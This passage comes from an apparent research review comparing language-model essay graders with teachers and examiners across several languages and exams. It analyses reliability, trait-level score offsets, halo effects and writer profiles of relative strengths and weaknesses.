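Here $\sigma^2_p$ is the variance between students, $\sigma^2_{pt}$ comes from students' relative performance changing from task to task, $\sigma^2_{pr}$ comes from raters favouring different students, and $\sigma^2_{ptr}$ is the remainder. For the people's holistic scores on stories, with two tasks and two raters, this gives

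$$\frac{0.286}{0.286+0.047+0.030+0.017} = .75$$

The models' figure for stories is .65. The gap between people and models is wider for emails, at .72 for people and .51 for models. For both types combined, with two tasks of each, Song and colleagues report .81 for people and .71 for models.

The trait coefficients appear only in a graph, but they can be calculated from the published variances. The table also gives the correlation between two raters who score the same text, averaged over stories and emails.

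| Score | Coefficient, people | Coefficient, models | Rater correlation, people | Rater correlation, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic | .81 | .68 | .80 | .60 |
| Task completion | .78 | .72 | .82 | .61 |
| Delivery | .74 | .68 | .80 | .56 |
| Language use | .72 | .67 | .81 | .53 |

The models' holistic coefficient works out to .68, not the reported .71, so one of the published numbers is probably wrong. Either way, the models' trait scores were about as reliable as their holistic scores.

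The human coefficient drops from .81 for the holistic score to .72 for language use, although the two human raters agreed equally well on both. It drops mainly because students' relative standing changed more from task to task on each trait than on the holistic score. The models, however, agreed with one another less on language use (.53) than on the holistic score (.60).

These coefficients describe a group of different models, not the consistency of any one model. They don't measure accuracy, since models could rank students alike and all be wrong. The results are more useful for deciding how to combine raters. Song and colleagues estimate that one person and two models would give more reliable holistic scores than three models. For emails, however, adding a second model to a pair made up of one person and one model would lower reliability, because the simple average would then give the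 models two-thirds of the weight.

### Two models on American school essays

A larger comparison uses the American school essays in ASAP, which have holistic scores, and the trait scores that ASAP++ later added. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B score essays from three of the tasks both holistically and by trait. Task 1 asked for a persuasive letter, and Tasks 4 and 6 each asked for a response to a reading passage.

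Huynh and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares essays two at a time. If there are no ties, tau is the share of pairs that the two graders put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau does not measure offsets, and Huynh and colleagues do not report them separately.

The fairest comparison is between prompts with three scored examples in both formats, where the models scored each trait in a separate request.

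| Task and model | Holistic | Highest trait | Lowest trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1, GPT-4o | .39 | word choice, .55 | conventions, .47 |
| Task 1, Llama 3.1 70B | .57 | ideas, .55 | conventions, .49 |
| Task 4, GPT-4o | .69 | content, .70 | language, .64 |
| Task 4, Llama 3.1 70B | .70 | content, .70 | language, .62 |
| Task 6, GPT-4o | .64 | content, .68 | language, .55 |
| Task 6, Llama 3.1 70B | .68 | content, .69 | language, .55 |

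On Task 1, GPT-4o agreed with human raters more closely on every trait than on the holistic score, while Llama agreed less closely on every trait. Both models scored the same essays and were compared with the same human scores, so the effect of format depended on the model. Huynh and colleagues suggest that splitting up the Task 1 rubric helps because the holistic version is complicated, but this can't be the whole explanation, since Llama used the same rubric. They tested differences between versions of each rubric but not between the two formats, so the smallest gaps in the table may be due to chance.

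On the other two tasks, agreement on content was similar to or slightly higher than agreement on the holistic score, and agreement on language was clearly lower. A constant difference in severity doesn't affect tau, so uniform harshness can't explain the low figures for conventions and language. On ELLIPSE, however, Llama's implied correlations were slightly higher for grammar and conventions than for vocabulary and phraseology, so even the same model doesn't always rank essays poorly on language.

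Although the essays are the same, different people gave the holistic and trait scores. For most ASAP tasks only one person scored the traits, so lower agreement on language could reflect that person's inconsistency. The rubrics also differ in what they cover. The instructions for Task 1 told holistic raters not to count errors in spelling, punctuation, grammar or usage, while ASAP++ scores conventions as a separate trait. That instruction may also explain some of the leniency toward small errors that Mathew and colleagues saw in the ASAP human scores.

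### Similar holistic scores, different trait scores

In *Comparison of Human and ChatGPT on Holistic and Analytic Scoring*, two people and ChatGPT scored 196 opinion paragraphs by 28 South Korean first-year students, both holistically and analytically. The average holistic scores did not differ significantly, but the people were stricter on content and organisation, and ChatGPT was stricter on language and mechanics. This pattern would be expected if the trait differences cancelled out in the holistic scores. Human and machine scores correlated strongly throughout, so they differed mainly in how strictly they scored the paragraphs.

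The lack of a significant holistic difference is weak evidence that the human and machine averages were equal. The analysis used independent-samples t-tests, which treat the two sets of scores as if they came from different paragraphs. A paired test would detect a smaller difference when two graders rank the same paragraphs similarly. The trait differences are more convincing because they appeared even with the less sensitive test. However, the students wrote seven paragraphs each on average, so the results may partly reflect a few writers' habits.

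### Twelve models on Brazilian exam essays

Sunkavalli's study used far more essays and newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sunkavalli selected 977 ENEM practice essays on eight topics to include a wide range of human scores. The twelve models had to return the scores in a short answer, without reasoning in writing first.

The exam scores five traits, which it calls competencies. *Essay-BR* (2021), which describes the collection, lists them as follows:

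1. Command of formal written Portuguese.
2. Keeping to the topic and the argumentative genre, and drawing on different areas of knowledge.
3. Selecting, organising and interpreting facts and arguments.
4. Use of the language structures that hold an argument together.
5. A proposal for solving the problem.

Each has a score from 0 to 200 in steps of 40. In the real exam, at least two people score each essay, and the result is the average of their scores. The practice essays have only one published set of scores each, from the correction websites.

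Eleven of the twelve models scored below the human reference. The most lenient and harshest models differed by 219 points, an average of 44 points per competency, which is slightly more than one step on the scale. Sunkavalli puts the 95% confidence interval for this difference at 212 to 226 points, so the choice of essays can't explain it. The order of the models changed little when Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese rubric.

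The models' correlations with the human reference fell in a narrow range, from .47 to .56. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest correlation but scored the essays 147 points too low on average. The correlations may be low partly because the website scores are unreliable. On four ASAP tasks with two trained raters, the best model's correlation with one rater was between .51 and .69, while the two raters' correlation with each other was between .62 and .77.

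Severity also varied much more between models than between those trained raters. On each ASAP task, the two raters' average scores differed by at most 1% of the score range, while the gap between the most lenient and harshest of 11 models was 15% to 33%. Even allowing for the larger number of models, severity varied 8 to 15 times as much between models as between the raters.

A model's severity on one exam was a poor predictor of its severity on another. Llama 3.3 70B was the only lenient model on ENEM, where it scored essays too high by 3% of the scale, but on ASAP Task 1 it scored them about 1.3 points too low on a scale from 1 to 6.

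Offsets also depended on essay quality. On ENEM, the models scored the weakest fifth 62 points too high on average and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. As with the earlier ASAP results, random error in the human scores would produce some of this pattern. To account for this, Sunkavalli grouped ASAP essays by the first rater's score and compared the models with the second rater. The pattern remained on Tasks 1 and 7, disappeared on Task 2 and reversed on Task 8, a long narrative. The models therefore do compress the range of scores on some tasks, but the ENEM figures probably exaggerate the effect.

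Sunkavalli estimates each model's offset on the five competencies but publishes only the offsets for total scores. The published results therefore don't show whether the models were harsher on formal Portuguese than on argument, although anyone could calculate this from the scores Sunkavalli released.

### One score instead of five

Sunkavalli also had 11 of the models score 125 of the ENEM essays with a single number from 0 to 1,000. For one model, let $m^{H}$ be this holistic score, $m^{A}$ the sum of its five competency scores and *h* the human total. The change in the model's offset between formats is

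$$\overline{(m^{H}-h)}-\overline{(m^{A}-h)} = \overline{m^{H}}-\overline{m^{A}}$$

where the bars mark averages over the essays. The human score drops out, so errors in the website scores can't affect the result.

Switching between holistic and analytic scoring shifted each model's severity by −0.79 to +0.41 human standard deviations, or roughly −140 to +75 points, since one standard deviation is about 180 points in this study. The two models at the extremes moved about 215 points relative to each other, nearly as much as the 219-point spread among the models under analytic scoring. Some models became harsher and others more lenient, but the paper does not specify which sign means harsher or which models moved most.

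The small sample is unlikely to explain shifts this large. When Sunkavalli compared versions of a model on the same essays, the score differences had standard deviations of 47 to 104 points. If the differences between formats vary by a similar amount, their average over 125 essays has a standard error of less than 10 points.

Rounding could explain part of the shifts. The competency scale has no 100, so Sunkavalli recorded a score of 100 as 80. If a model gave an essay 100 for all five competencies, the recorded total would be 400 instead of 500. The size of this effect depends on how often each model gave scores that were not on the scale.

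The human reference was still the sum of five trait scores, and people might also score an essay differently if they judged it as a whole. The rescoring therefore shows that format changes a model's severity, but not which format brings its scores closer to human scores. Sunkavalli reports only the change in severity, so it is also unclear whether the models ranked the essays better in one format.

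In the AP Chinese results, each model's average holistic score minus the average of its trait scores ranges from −0.33 points for Gemini 2.0 to +0.17 for DeepSeek R1, or about −0.4 to +0.2 human standard deviations. This range is about half as wide as on ENEM. The AP Chinese models gave all four scores in one answer, which probably kept the scores consistent, whereas the ENEM models gave the holistic score in a separate request. A school that measures a model's offset on trait totals can't assume that correcting by that offset will also work for the model's holistic scores.

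## Comparisons with teachers and examiners on content, organisation and language

A school that adopts an automated grader wants it to score as its own teachers would. Several studies compare automated graders with working teachers, lecturers and exam raters on writing in German, Italian, Turkish and English. Their results help show whether the pattern from ELLIPSE and DREsS, where Llama 3.1 70B was harshest on language, recurs elsewhere. Most of the models that gave trait scores in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the sizes of their offsets are less informative than a direction of offset that recurs across models, languages and rubrics.

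### Content

The largest content offsets come from German schools. In *Can AI grade your essays?* (Seßler, Fürstenberg and colleagues, 2024), 37 teachers scored 20 stories by pupils in Years 7 and 8, with three to seven teachers per story. They rated each story overall and on nine criteria, using a six-point scale from "Not true at all" to "Fully applies". Five models scored every story ten times on the same criteria. The table covers two OpenAI models, GPT-4o (which the paper calls GPT-4) and o1. The offsets are the differences between the published averages.

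| Criterion | Teachers' average | GPT-4o offset | o1 offset | o1 rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content: headline | 3.61 | +0.79 | +1.35 | .70 |
| Content: introduction | 3.85 | +0.60 | +1.02 | .13 |
| Content: main part | 3.77 | +0.61 | +1.01 | .47 |
| Content: conclusion | 3.76 | +0.44 | +0.78 | .71 |
| Content: plot logic | 3.93 | +0.88 | +1.26 | .61 |
| Language: imagery | 3.99 | +0.23 | +0.79 | .74 |
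| Language: speech and inner monologue | 3.71 | +0.09 | +0.71 | .81 |
| Language: expression and sentence structure | 3.74 | +0.27 | +0.37 | .68 |
| Language: spelling and punctuation | 3.43 | −0.08 | −0.52 | .81 |

Both models scored all five content criteria too high. Subtracting the offset would bring o1's conclusion scores close to the teachers', but its introduction scores would still be almost unrelated to theirs. The correlation for introductions is very uncertain because it is based on only 20 stories (95% confidence interval about −.33 to .54).

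With each generation, OpenAI's models ranked the stories more as teachers did, but they also became more lenient on content. The rank correlation with teachers on the overall judgement rose from .42 for GPT-3.5 to .58 for GPT-4o and .74 for o1, while the average content offset rose from +0.41 to +0.66 and +1.08. The prompt may have encouraged leniency, because it defined only the two ends of the scale and not what separates a 4 from a 5.

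Kim, Lee and Shin (2025), in *The potential advantages of using an LLM-based chatbot for automated writing evaluation*, found a much smaller offset with a more detailed prompt. Two certified English teachers scored 465 short narratives by South Korean high school students on a five-point scale. A chatbot based on GPT-4 Turbo, given the rubric and sample scores, averaged 0.19 points higher than the teachers on content. Its content scores correlated at .90 and .91 with those of the two teachers, whose scores correlated at .88 with each other. The wide range of quality probably raised these correlations, since the content scores had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points.

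A model that gives every essay the same high score can also produce a positive offset. Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment*, had five models score 67 project proposals from an Italian master's course in psychology. The human average for pertinence was 5.59 out of 6. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 gave every proposal a 6 on this trait, so their offset of +0.41 was the largest possible. Offsets on the other content traits had no consistent direction, ranging from −0.32 to +0.47 for originality and from −0.33 to +0.64 for feasibility.

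Agreement on the Italian total scores was close to zero, with QWKs between −.04 and .02. DeepSeek's average total was within half a point of the human average on a 30-point scale, but its correlation with the human totals was only .02. Comparing averages alone would therefore have hidden how little its ranking of the proposals matched the staff's. Unreliable human scores may partly explain the low agreement. Most proposals received high marks, and the course did not record which of its two raters gave each score, so nobody can calculate their agreement.

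*ChatGPT-4o as an automated scoring tool for writing assessment* (Karaçeper and Kıray, 2026) compared GPT-4o with 13 lecturers at a Turkish university, who worked in pairs to score argumentative essays by students learning English. The rubric gives up to 16 points for format, which mixes content with organisation in a checklist of parts such as a thesis statement, topic sentences and supporting details. GPT-4o received the rubric and 28 scored examples, then scored another 212 essays. Its average format score was 9.93, lower than the lecturers' 12.31.

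The type of rubric may explain the change of direction. A model can easily rate an introduction as interesting, but with a checklist it has to withhold points for each part it doesn't find. The AP Chinese models also had specific requirements to check, and they too scored task completion too low. But none of these studies applied both types of rubric to the same essays, so differences in the models, writers or raters could be responsible instead.

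### Organisation

Automated scores for organisation are higher than human scores in some comparisons and lower in others, partly because rubrics define organisation differently. The Italian rubric covers the coherence and logical structure of the whole proposal, and all five models scored this higher than humans did, by 0.24 to 1.58 points out of 10. Kim and colleagues' chatbot also scored organisation 0.19 points higher. The Turkish format score depends on the required parts of an essay. A grader could find an essay coherent and still deduct points for a missing concluding sentence, so these results don't necessarily conflict.

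Some of the remaining variation may be due to chance. *Statistical and qualitative analysis of ChatGPT and human raters* (Gülden, Bilge and Kanık Uysal, 2026) compared three writing experts with GPT-3.5 on 14 texts by trainee teachers of Turkish. The model's organisation scores averaged 0.61 points lower than the experts' on a scale from 7 to 20. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published scores, runs from about −2.3 to +1.1, so the true offset could be in either direction.

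Gülden and colleagues also describe the reliability of the total scores as good, with a coefficient of .773. But the correlation between GPT-3.5's totals and the experts' average totals, calculated from the same scores, is below .1. The published coefficient may include the experts' agreement with one another, which would overstate how well the model agreed with them.

*AI-assisted vs. teacher-based assessment of EFL students' writing* (2026) concludes that AI has difficulty with content and organisation, but the study used 11 compositions and three teachers.

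Larger studies give little reason to think that models are especially bad at ranking essays on organisation. The chatbot's organisation scores correlated at .90 and .89 with those of the two South Korean teachers. The teachers' scores correlated with each other at .85, so even a perfect grader would reach a correlation of only about .92 with either of them.

Aydın, Kışla and colleagues (2025), in *Automated scoring in the era of artificial intelligence*, had GPT-4o score 590 complaint emails by learners of Turkish. Each email also had a score from one of 20 experienced examiners. The correlation between GPT-4o's scores and the examiners' was .61 for coherence and cohesion, the same as for grammar and higher than for vocabulary (.52) or spelling and punctuation (.53). It was highest for task completion (.65) and lowest for the format of the text (.44).

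### Language

Harsh language scores also occur outside ELLIPSE and DREsS, most extremely in the Turkish university exam. Its style score gives one point each for linking words, grammar, mechanics and vocabulary. The lecturers averaged 2.21 out of 4 and GPT-4o averaged 0.38, an offset of 46% of the available points, compared with 15% for format. The rubric probably magnified the difference. An essay earns each point only if its errors stay within a set limit, so a grader that counts slightly more errors than the lecturers can take away the whole point.

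Adjusting the average would do little to improve these scores. GPT-4o's QWK for style was .05, and removing the offset would raise it only to about .15, a much smaller gain than for Llama on ELLIPSE grammar. GPT-4o's most common style score was 0, and shifting every score by the same amount cannot separate essays that all received a 0. The lecturers' QWK with each other was .79, so people could score style consistently.

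In the South Korean study, the chatbot scored language use 0.22 points below the teachers' average: 0.38 below the first teacher and 0.05 below the second. It also rated language lower relative to content than either teacher did. Its average was 0.72 points lower for language than for content, compared with gaps of 0.16 and 0.48 for the teachers. This difference is not apparent in the total scores, where the chatbot's average was only 0.16 points above the teachers'.

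Among the language traits in the German results, the o1 model scored imagery, speech and expression higher than the teachers did, but spelling and punctuation 0.52 points lower. Seßler and colleagues report that the spelling difference was not statistically significant (*p* = .14), but they used a test for independent samples, as the earlier study of South Korean paragraphs did. The published correlation and standard deviations suggest that a paired comparison would give the average difference a standard error of about 0.15 points. The choice of stories is therefore unlikely to explain the offset, although a different group of teachers might have produced another result.

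Some graders were lenient on language. Mixtral scored German spelling 0.97 points too high, but its scores barely correlated with the teachers' and varied greatly between runs. GPT-3.5 scored the Turkish trainees' mechanics 0.36 points too high on a scale from 2 to 5 because it gave all 14 texts a 4. Neither result is strong evidence of how strictly the model judged errors. GPT-3.5's spelling scores in the German study are better evidence of leniency, because they averaged 0.37 points too high and still correlated at .73 with the teachers'.

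Whether an essay is handwritten or typed may also affect its scores. Karimi, in *A Comparative Analysis of Human and AI-Based Assessments of Second Language Essays*, had ten people and GPT-4 score 75 exam essays in both forms. GPT-4 was generally consistent, but its scores on specific traits varied systematically with the format. An exam board that scans handwritten scripts therefore can't rely on trait offsets measured on typed ones.

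### Evidence from test providers

Test providers have thousands of real exam scripts and examiners trained to use a common scale. *Operational Validation Evidence for the LANGUAGECERT Automated Writing Scoring System* (Coniam, Lampropoulou and Megaritis, 2025) reports results for 2,394 people who each completed two writing tasks. LanguageCert's automated grader combines measures such as sentence length with a version of BERT trained on scored scripts.

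The rank correlation between automated and human totals was .87 on both tasks. By criterion, it was .84 for grammar, .83 to .84 for vocabulary, .81 for task fulfilment and .75 to .76 for organisation. Totals would normally correlate best because random errors partly cancel when scores are added. Coniam and colleagues link the weaker result for organisation to the difficulty of scoring how well the parts of a text connect. But they do not report how closely the examiners agreed with each other on each criterion, so the cause could instead be that examiners scored organisation less consistently.

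On average, the automated totals were 0.45 and 0.37 points below the human totals on a 32-point scale, giving standardised mean differences of about −.08 and −.06, well within the .15 limit. Coniam and colleagues don't report offsets by criterion, so harsh scores on some traits could still be cancelling out lenient scores on others. The grader also used less of the scale. Its highest totals were 28 and 27, while examiners gave the best scripts 32.

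About 1.5% of the automated scores differed enough from the human ones to need review, compared with about 10% when two examiners score a script. These rates are not directly comparable, as Coniam and colleagues acknowledge, because the automated score was compared with the final human mark, which already reflected double marking and, for disputed scripts, a chief examiner's decision. They don't state whether any of the test takers' scripts were among the 2,232 that trained the grader. Any overlap would make its results look better than they would be on new scripts.

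A provider's own validation can show that a grader works for its tasks, candidates and scale, which an exam board needs to know first, but not how a prompted model would perform in a school. Providers also have a commercial interest in good results, and outsiders can't check the results without access to the scripts. LanguageCert plans further studies with several independent raters per script and tests of fairness between groups. The multi-rater study would fill the largest gap if it included offsets by trait.

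*A Comparative Study of the Human, Automated Scoring Model, and GPT-4 Ratings* (Suhan and Wolf, 2026) compares human ratings of 1,908 responses with scores from a trained automated engine and from GPT-4 prompted in two ways. The responses come from three tasks in TOEFL Junior Writing, an ETS test for young learners of English. The test uses that engine for scoring (Wolf, *AI-Based Feedback for TOEFL Junior® Writing Practice Tasks*).

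GPT-4's performance varied with the measure of agreement, the type of task and the version of the test, so one good result on one task is weak evidence that a prompted model could replace trained graders. An earlier study, *Rating Short L2 Essays on the CEFR Scale with GPT-4* (2023), found that GPT-4 rated essays almost as well as trained graders when its prompt included scored examples.

### Why language scores may be harsh and content scores lenient

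The Turkish emails give some support to Kucia and colleagues' suggestion that people forgive errors if the meaning is clear. Aydın and colleagues examined the emails on which GPT-4o and the examiner differed by at least 4 points out of 10. They suggest that GPT-4o marked down wrong word endings and word choices where examiners accepted an understandable message. But these were extreme cases, and over all 590 emails GPT-4o averaged 0.09 points above the examiners, so any harshness on language was either too small to lower the total or offset by leniency elsewhere.

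Karaçeper and Kıray interviewed five of the Turkish lecturers. Most thought that ChatGPT followed the rubric more strictly than they did, and some admitted that a student's effort or creativity influenced their scores. These opinions support the idea that human raters are tolerant, but they don't measure it. One lecturer expected little disagreement on style because "mistakes are mistakes", but relative to the points available, GPT-4o's offset was three times as large for style as for format.

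Content scores are too high, likely because models miss faults in content. Tolerance of errors can't explain these scores. A reader can see a spelling mistake in a single word but may have to compare a text with its title or task to notice an irrelevant argument. One of Gülden and colleagues' experts noticed that a title about the world of imagination didn't fit a text about the benefits of reading, but GPT-3.5 praised the text's strong argument and supporting details. In the Turkish exam, GPT-4o gave an off-topic essay 12 out of 20 and changed the score to 4 only after a request to check the essay's relevance.

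Examiners may also use information from outside the rubric. In Aydın and colleagues' study, some examiners lowered their scores for passages that GPT-4o had scored highly because the passages seemed to come from the internet. In such cases the machine's score is higher because the examiner doubts that the student wrote the text.

Missing information about the writer explains harsh language scores at most in part. Seßler and colleagues told the models that a 13-year-old had written each story, and o1 still scored spelling too low. Kim and colleagues told their chatbot that the writers were Korean learners and that it must not deduct points for minor grammatical errors in comprehensible essays, but it still scored language below the teachers' average. Neither study tested a prompt without this information, so the information may still have reduced the offset.

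Overlap between traits could make a model more lenient than teachers on content and harsher on language. Suppose a badly constructed sentence hides a student's argument. A teacher might deduct a point from content because the argument is unclear, while a model might infer the intended meaning and deduct the point from language. Their totals would match, but their trait scores would differ in opposite directions. The South Korean results fit this account, with a small total offset and opposite offsets on content and language, but the Turkish exam results don't, because GPT-4o was harsh on both parts of the rubric. Researchers could test the idea by correcting the grammar in some essays and checking whether teachers' content scores rise more than the model's.

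Models may also give language more weight than lecturers do in overall marks. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 psychology assignments from three UK universities. Text measures such as vocabulary, sentence complexity and length, together with the university each assignment came from, explained 32% to 37% of the variation in each model's marks, but 11% of the variation in lecturers' marks. Random error in the human marks can't account for the whole gap, since even if their reliability were .5, correcting for it would raise the human figure only to about 22%.

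Corsi and colleagues also conclude that complex sentences raised the models' marks but not the lecturers'. This is less certain, because the estimated effect on the lecturers' marks was close to zero but had a 95% confidence interval from about −0.32 to +0.34. The true effect could therefore be about as large as the models' combined estimate of 0.34. Rewarding complex sentences is also different from punishing mistakes, and the study used only overall marks, so it can't show whether these newer models score language too low.

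On average, all three newer models marked 0.8 to 4.2 marks out of 100 below the lecturers. Each model's offset changed by no more than one mark between universities, but its ability to rank assignments changed much more. GPT-5.4's QWK was .61 at Cambridge and .28 at Manchester Metropolitan. The prompts included each university's usual distribution of marks, which probably helped keep the averages stable.

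All these explanations are harder to test with small groups of human raters. In Aydın and colleagues' data, the examiner's identity accounted for about a third of the variation in the difference between GPT-4o's score and the human score. This offset varied between examiners with a standard deviation of about one point out of 10, so the same model could score a point lower than one examiner and a point higher than another.

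### Direction by study and trait

Comparing a grader's content and language offsets removes any severity that applies equally to both. On this comparison, graders often score language more harshly, even when their language scores are not too low. In the German study, o1's average offset was +1.08 for content and +0.34 for language, and GPT-4o's was +0.66 and +0.13. The South Korean chatbot and GPT-4o in the Turkish exam were also harsher on language than on the other traits. But Mixtral was about equally lenient on content and language in the German stories, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slightly harsher on task completion than on language use in AP Chinese.

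In the table, "higher" means that the grader's average was above the human average, and "uncertain" means that the data don't establish a direction.

| Study and grader | Essays | Content | Organisation | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seßler and colleagues, o1 | 20 German stories | Higher | Not separate | Spelling lower, other criteria higher |
| Seßler and colleagues, GPT-4o | 20 German stories | Higher | Not separate | Spelling about equal, other criteria slightly higher |
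| Seßler and colleagues, Mixtral | 20 German stories | Higher | Not separate | Higher |
| Gaggioli and colleagues, five models | 67 Italian proposals | Mixed | Higher | Not scored |
| Kim and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo | 465 English narratives | Higher | Higher | Lower |
| Karaçeper and Kıray, GPT-4o | 212 English essays | Lower (combined with organisation) | Lower (combined with content) | Much lower |
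| Gülden and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | 14 Turkish texts | Uncertain | Uncertain | Mechanics higher, other traits uncertain |
| *Comparison of Human and ChatGPT on Holistic and Analytic Scoring* | 196 English paragraphs | Higher | Higher | Lower |
| Jiao and colleagues, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 120 AP Chinese texts | Lower | Not scored | Lower |
| Kucia and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B | DREsS | Higher | Lower | Lower |
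| Kucia and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B | ELLIPSE | Not scored | Slightly lower (cohesion) | Lower |

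## Whether trait scores are separate judgements

A program can agree well with human raters on every trait without scoring the traits separately. Suppose it gives each essay one overall score and reports that score for content, organisation and language. If overall quality correlates at .9 with the human scores for each trait, the program could reach .9 on all three by measuring only overall quality. But a student with strong ideas and weak grammar would get the same score for every trait and learn nothing about what to work on.

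### Real overlap and halo

Trait scores from human raters can rise and fall together because the traits overlap or because the rater is biased. Eckes and Jin (2022), in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, call the overlap true halo and the bias illusory halo.

One way to separate illusory halo from true halo is to have different people score different traits. Lai, Wolfe and Vickers, in *Differentiation of Illusory and True Halo in Writing Scores*, had six groups of raters score responses to an expository writing task. Four groups each scored a single trait, one group scored several traits and one gave holistic scores. The group that scored several traits showed illusory halo, and Lai and colleagues could distinguish at best two factors in the trait scores. Humphry and Heldsinger (2014) found that the usual grid design of rubrics also led raters in a large testing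 programme to score in a way that would normally look like halo.

Human trait scores may therefore contain less separate information than a rubric suggests, and these are the scores that automated graders have to match.

### Asking for one trait and asking for overall quality

Bannò and colleagues investigated the problem using ICNALE GRA, keeping only the 12 raters whose scores fitted a Rasch model acceptably on all eleven scales. They counted the fit as acceptable if the rater's infit was between 0.5 and 1.5. Infit compares the squared differences between a rater's scores and the model's predictions with the size expected under the model, and a value of 1 means the two match. A high value means erratic scoring, and a low one means scoring that is too predictable, as can happen when a rater avoids the ends of the scale.

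Bannò and colleagues then refitted the model to these 12 raters' scores and used it to calculate a "fair average" for each essay, the score a rater of average severity would be expected to give it. Since all 12 scored every essay, the fair averages rank the essays as plain averages would. The selection checks each scale separately, so it doesn't screen out halo. A rater who gave every trait the same score, based on an overall impression, could pass all eleven checks.

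The test covered GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Each model scored each trait in a separate request, so its score for one trait couldn't directly influence the next. The table gives rank correlations with the human reference for three traits. The first figure in each cell uses the grader's score for that trait, and the second uses its holistic score.

| Grader | Complexity | Logicality | Willingness to communicate |
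|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | .848 / .927 | .810 / .921 | .340 / .910 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | .814 / .758 | .824 / .771 | .554 / .724 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | .753 / .738 | .769 / .764 | .457 / .754 |
| One human rater | .737 / .763 | .723 / .762 | .696 / .750 |

GPT-4.1's holistic score tracked the human complexity score better than its own complexity score did (.927 against .848). The same was true of the other two traits, and of a single human rater on all three. A researcher who saw only the .927 might conclude that GPT-4.1 was excellent at judging complexity, even though it was not asked to judge complexity when it gave the holistic score.

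This is possible because the human reference scores barely separate the traits from overall quality. The holistic reference correlates at .993 with complexity, .982 with logicality and .976 with willingness to communicate. Real overlap alone is unlikely to explain figures this high. The 12-rater averages for holistic quality and complexity each have a reliability of about .94, judging by how well individual raters agreed with the reference. If the errors in the two averages were independent, their correlation should not exceed about .94 either. The same misjudgements must therefore appear in both scores. Halo would cause this, but so would raters misjudging an essay's complexity and letting that influence their holistic score.

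Llama's trait scores for complexity and logicality did better than its holistic score, but this does not necessarily show that it judged the traits separately. Asking for complexity may have produced a better measure of overall quality. Llama's complexity score correlates at .814 with the complexity reference, and the complexity and holistic references agree so closely that the same score must correlate at between .74 and .88 with the holistic reference. That range includes the .781 that Llama's holistic score reached.

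Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. Under the instructions for willingness to communicate, a writer with limited English can be very willing to communicate, and vice versa. Yet the human raters ranked the essays on this trait almost exactly as they did on overall quality. GPT-4.1's correlation of .340 could mean that it scored willingness badly, or that it followed the definition more literally than the human raters did.

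### A profile for each writer

Bannò and colleagues propose comparing a writer's traits with each other instead of comparing writers on each trait. Let $s_{ik}$ be the score of essay *i* on trait *k*, with mean $\bar s_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ over all the essays. The first step is to standardise each trait:

$$z_{ik}=\frac{s_{ik}-\bar s_k}{\sigma_k}$$

The second is to subtract the writer's own average over the *K* traits:

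$$d_{ik}=z_{ik}-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{l=1}^{K} z_{il}$$

(Bannò and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, which only reverses the sign.) A trait is a relative weakness if *d* is at least one standard deviation below zero, and a relative strength if it is at least one standard deviation above. The standard deviation is that of *d* for that trait over all the essays.

Here is an invented student, Mina, with four trait scores. The brackets give the class mean and standard deviation.

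| Trait | Human score | Machine score | *z*, both | *d*, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 4.4 (3.2, 0.8) | 4.2 (3.6, 0.4) | +1.5 | +0.75 |
| Organisation | 3.4 (3.0, 0.8) | 3.3 (3.0, 0.6) | +0.5 | −0.25 |
| Vocabulary | 3.7 (3.1, 0.6) | 3.3 (2.8, 0.5) | +1.0 | +0.25 |
| Grammar | 3.0 (3.0, 0.7) | 2.0 (2.0, 0.5) | 0 | −0.75 |

Mina's standardised scores average +0.75. If the standard deviation of *d* is 0.5 for every trait, content is a relative strength and grammar a relative weakness, even though Mina's grammar is exactly average for the class. A grader whose trait scores reflected only overall quality would give Mina the same *z* on all four traits, so every *d* would be zero and the scores would show no relative strengths or weaknesses.

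The machine in this example scores grammar a full point lower than people do and uses a narrower range on every trait, yet its profile of Mina is identical to theirs because standardising removes both the offset and the score compression. The profile test and an analysis of offsets therefore can't replace each other. A grader might identify every student's weakest trait correctly and still give the whole class alarmingly low grammar scores. Another might have no offset on any trait and still fail to identify which students need help with grammar.

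A teacher using such profiles would need a batch of essays to calculate the means, and the profiles would not show a weakness that the whole class shared.

### Models and human raters on the profile test

To score the test, Bannò and colleagues combined precision *P*, the share of a grader's flags that match the reference, with recall *R*, the share of the reference's flags that the grader finds:

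$$F_{0.5}=\frac{1.25\,PR}{0.25\,P+R}$$

This measure gives more weight to precision than to recall, since a false flag could mislead a student. The results are adjusted as if 10% of essays had each weakness or strength, so flagging every essay would score 12 out of 100. The table gives averages over the ten traits.

| Grader | Relative weaknesses | Relative strengths |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 34 | 32 |
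| Llama 3.1 70B | 31 | 36 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 28 | 32 |
| One human rater | 31 | 35 |
| Two human raters, averaged | 37 | 39 |
| Three human raters, averaged | 46 | 48 |

Qwen's figure for weaknesses should probably be 30. One of the ten results behind it is 15.71 in one of the paper's tables and 34.77 in another. The 15.71 looks like a copying error, because it is also the percentage of essays with that weakness.

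The models and a single trained rater seem to have done about equally well at finding strengths and weaknesses, and none of them did very well. Bannò and colleagues conclude that models tend to be better than a single rater at finding weaknesses and people better at finding strengths, but the averages barely support this. Only GPT-4.1 beat the single rater on weaknesses, and Llama beat the single rater on strengths. On average, two raters were enough to beat every model, though for logicality it took three.

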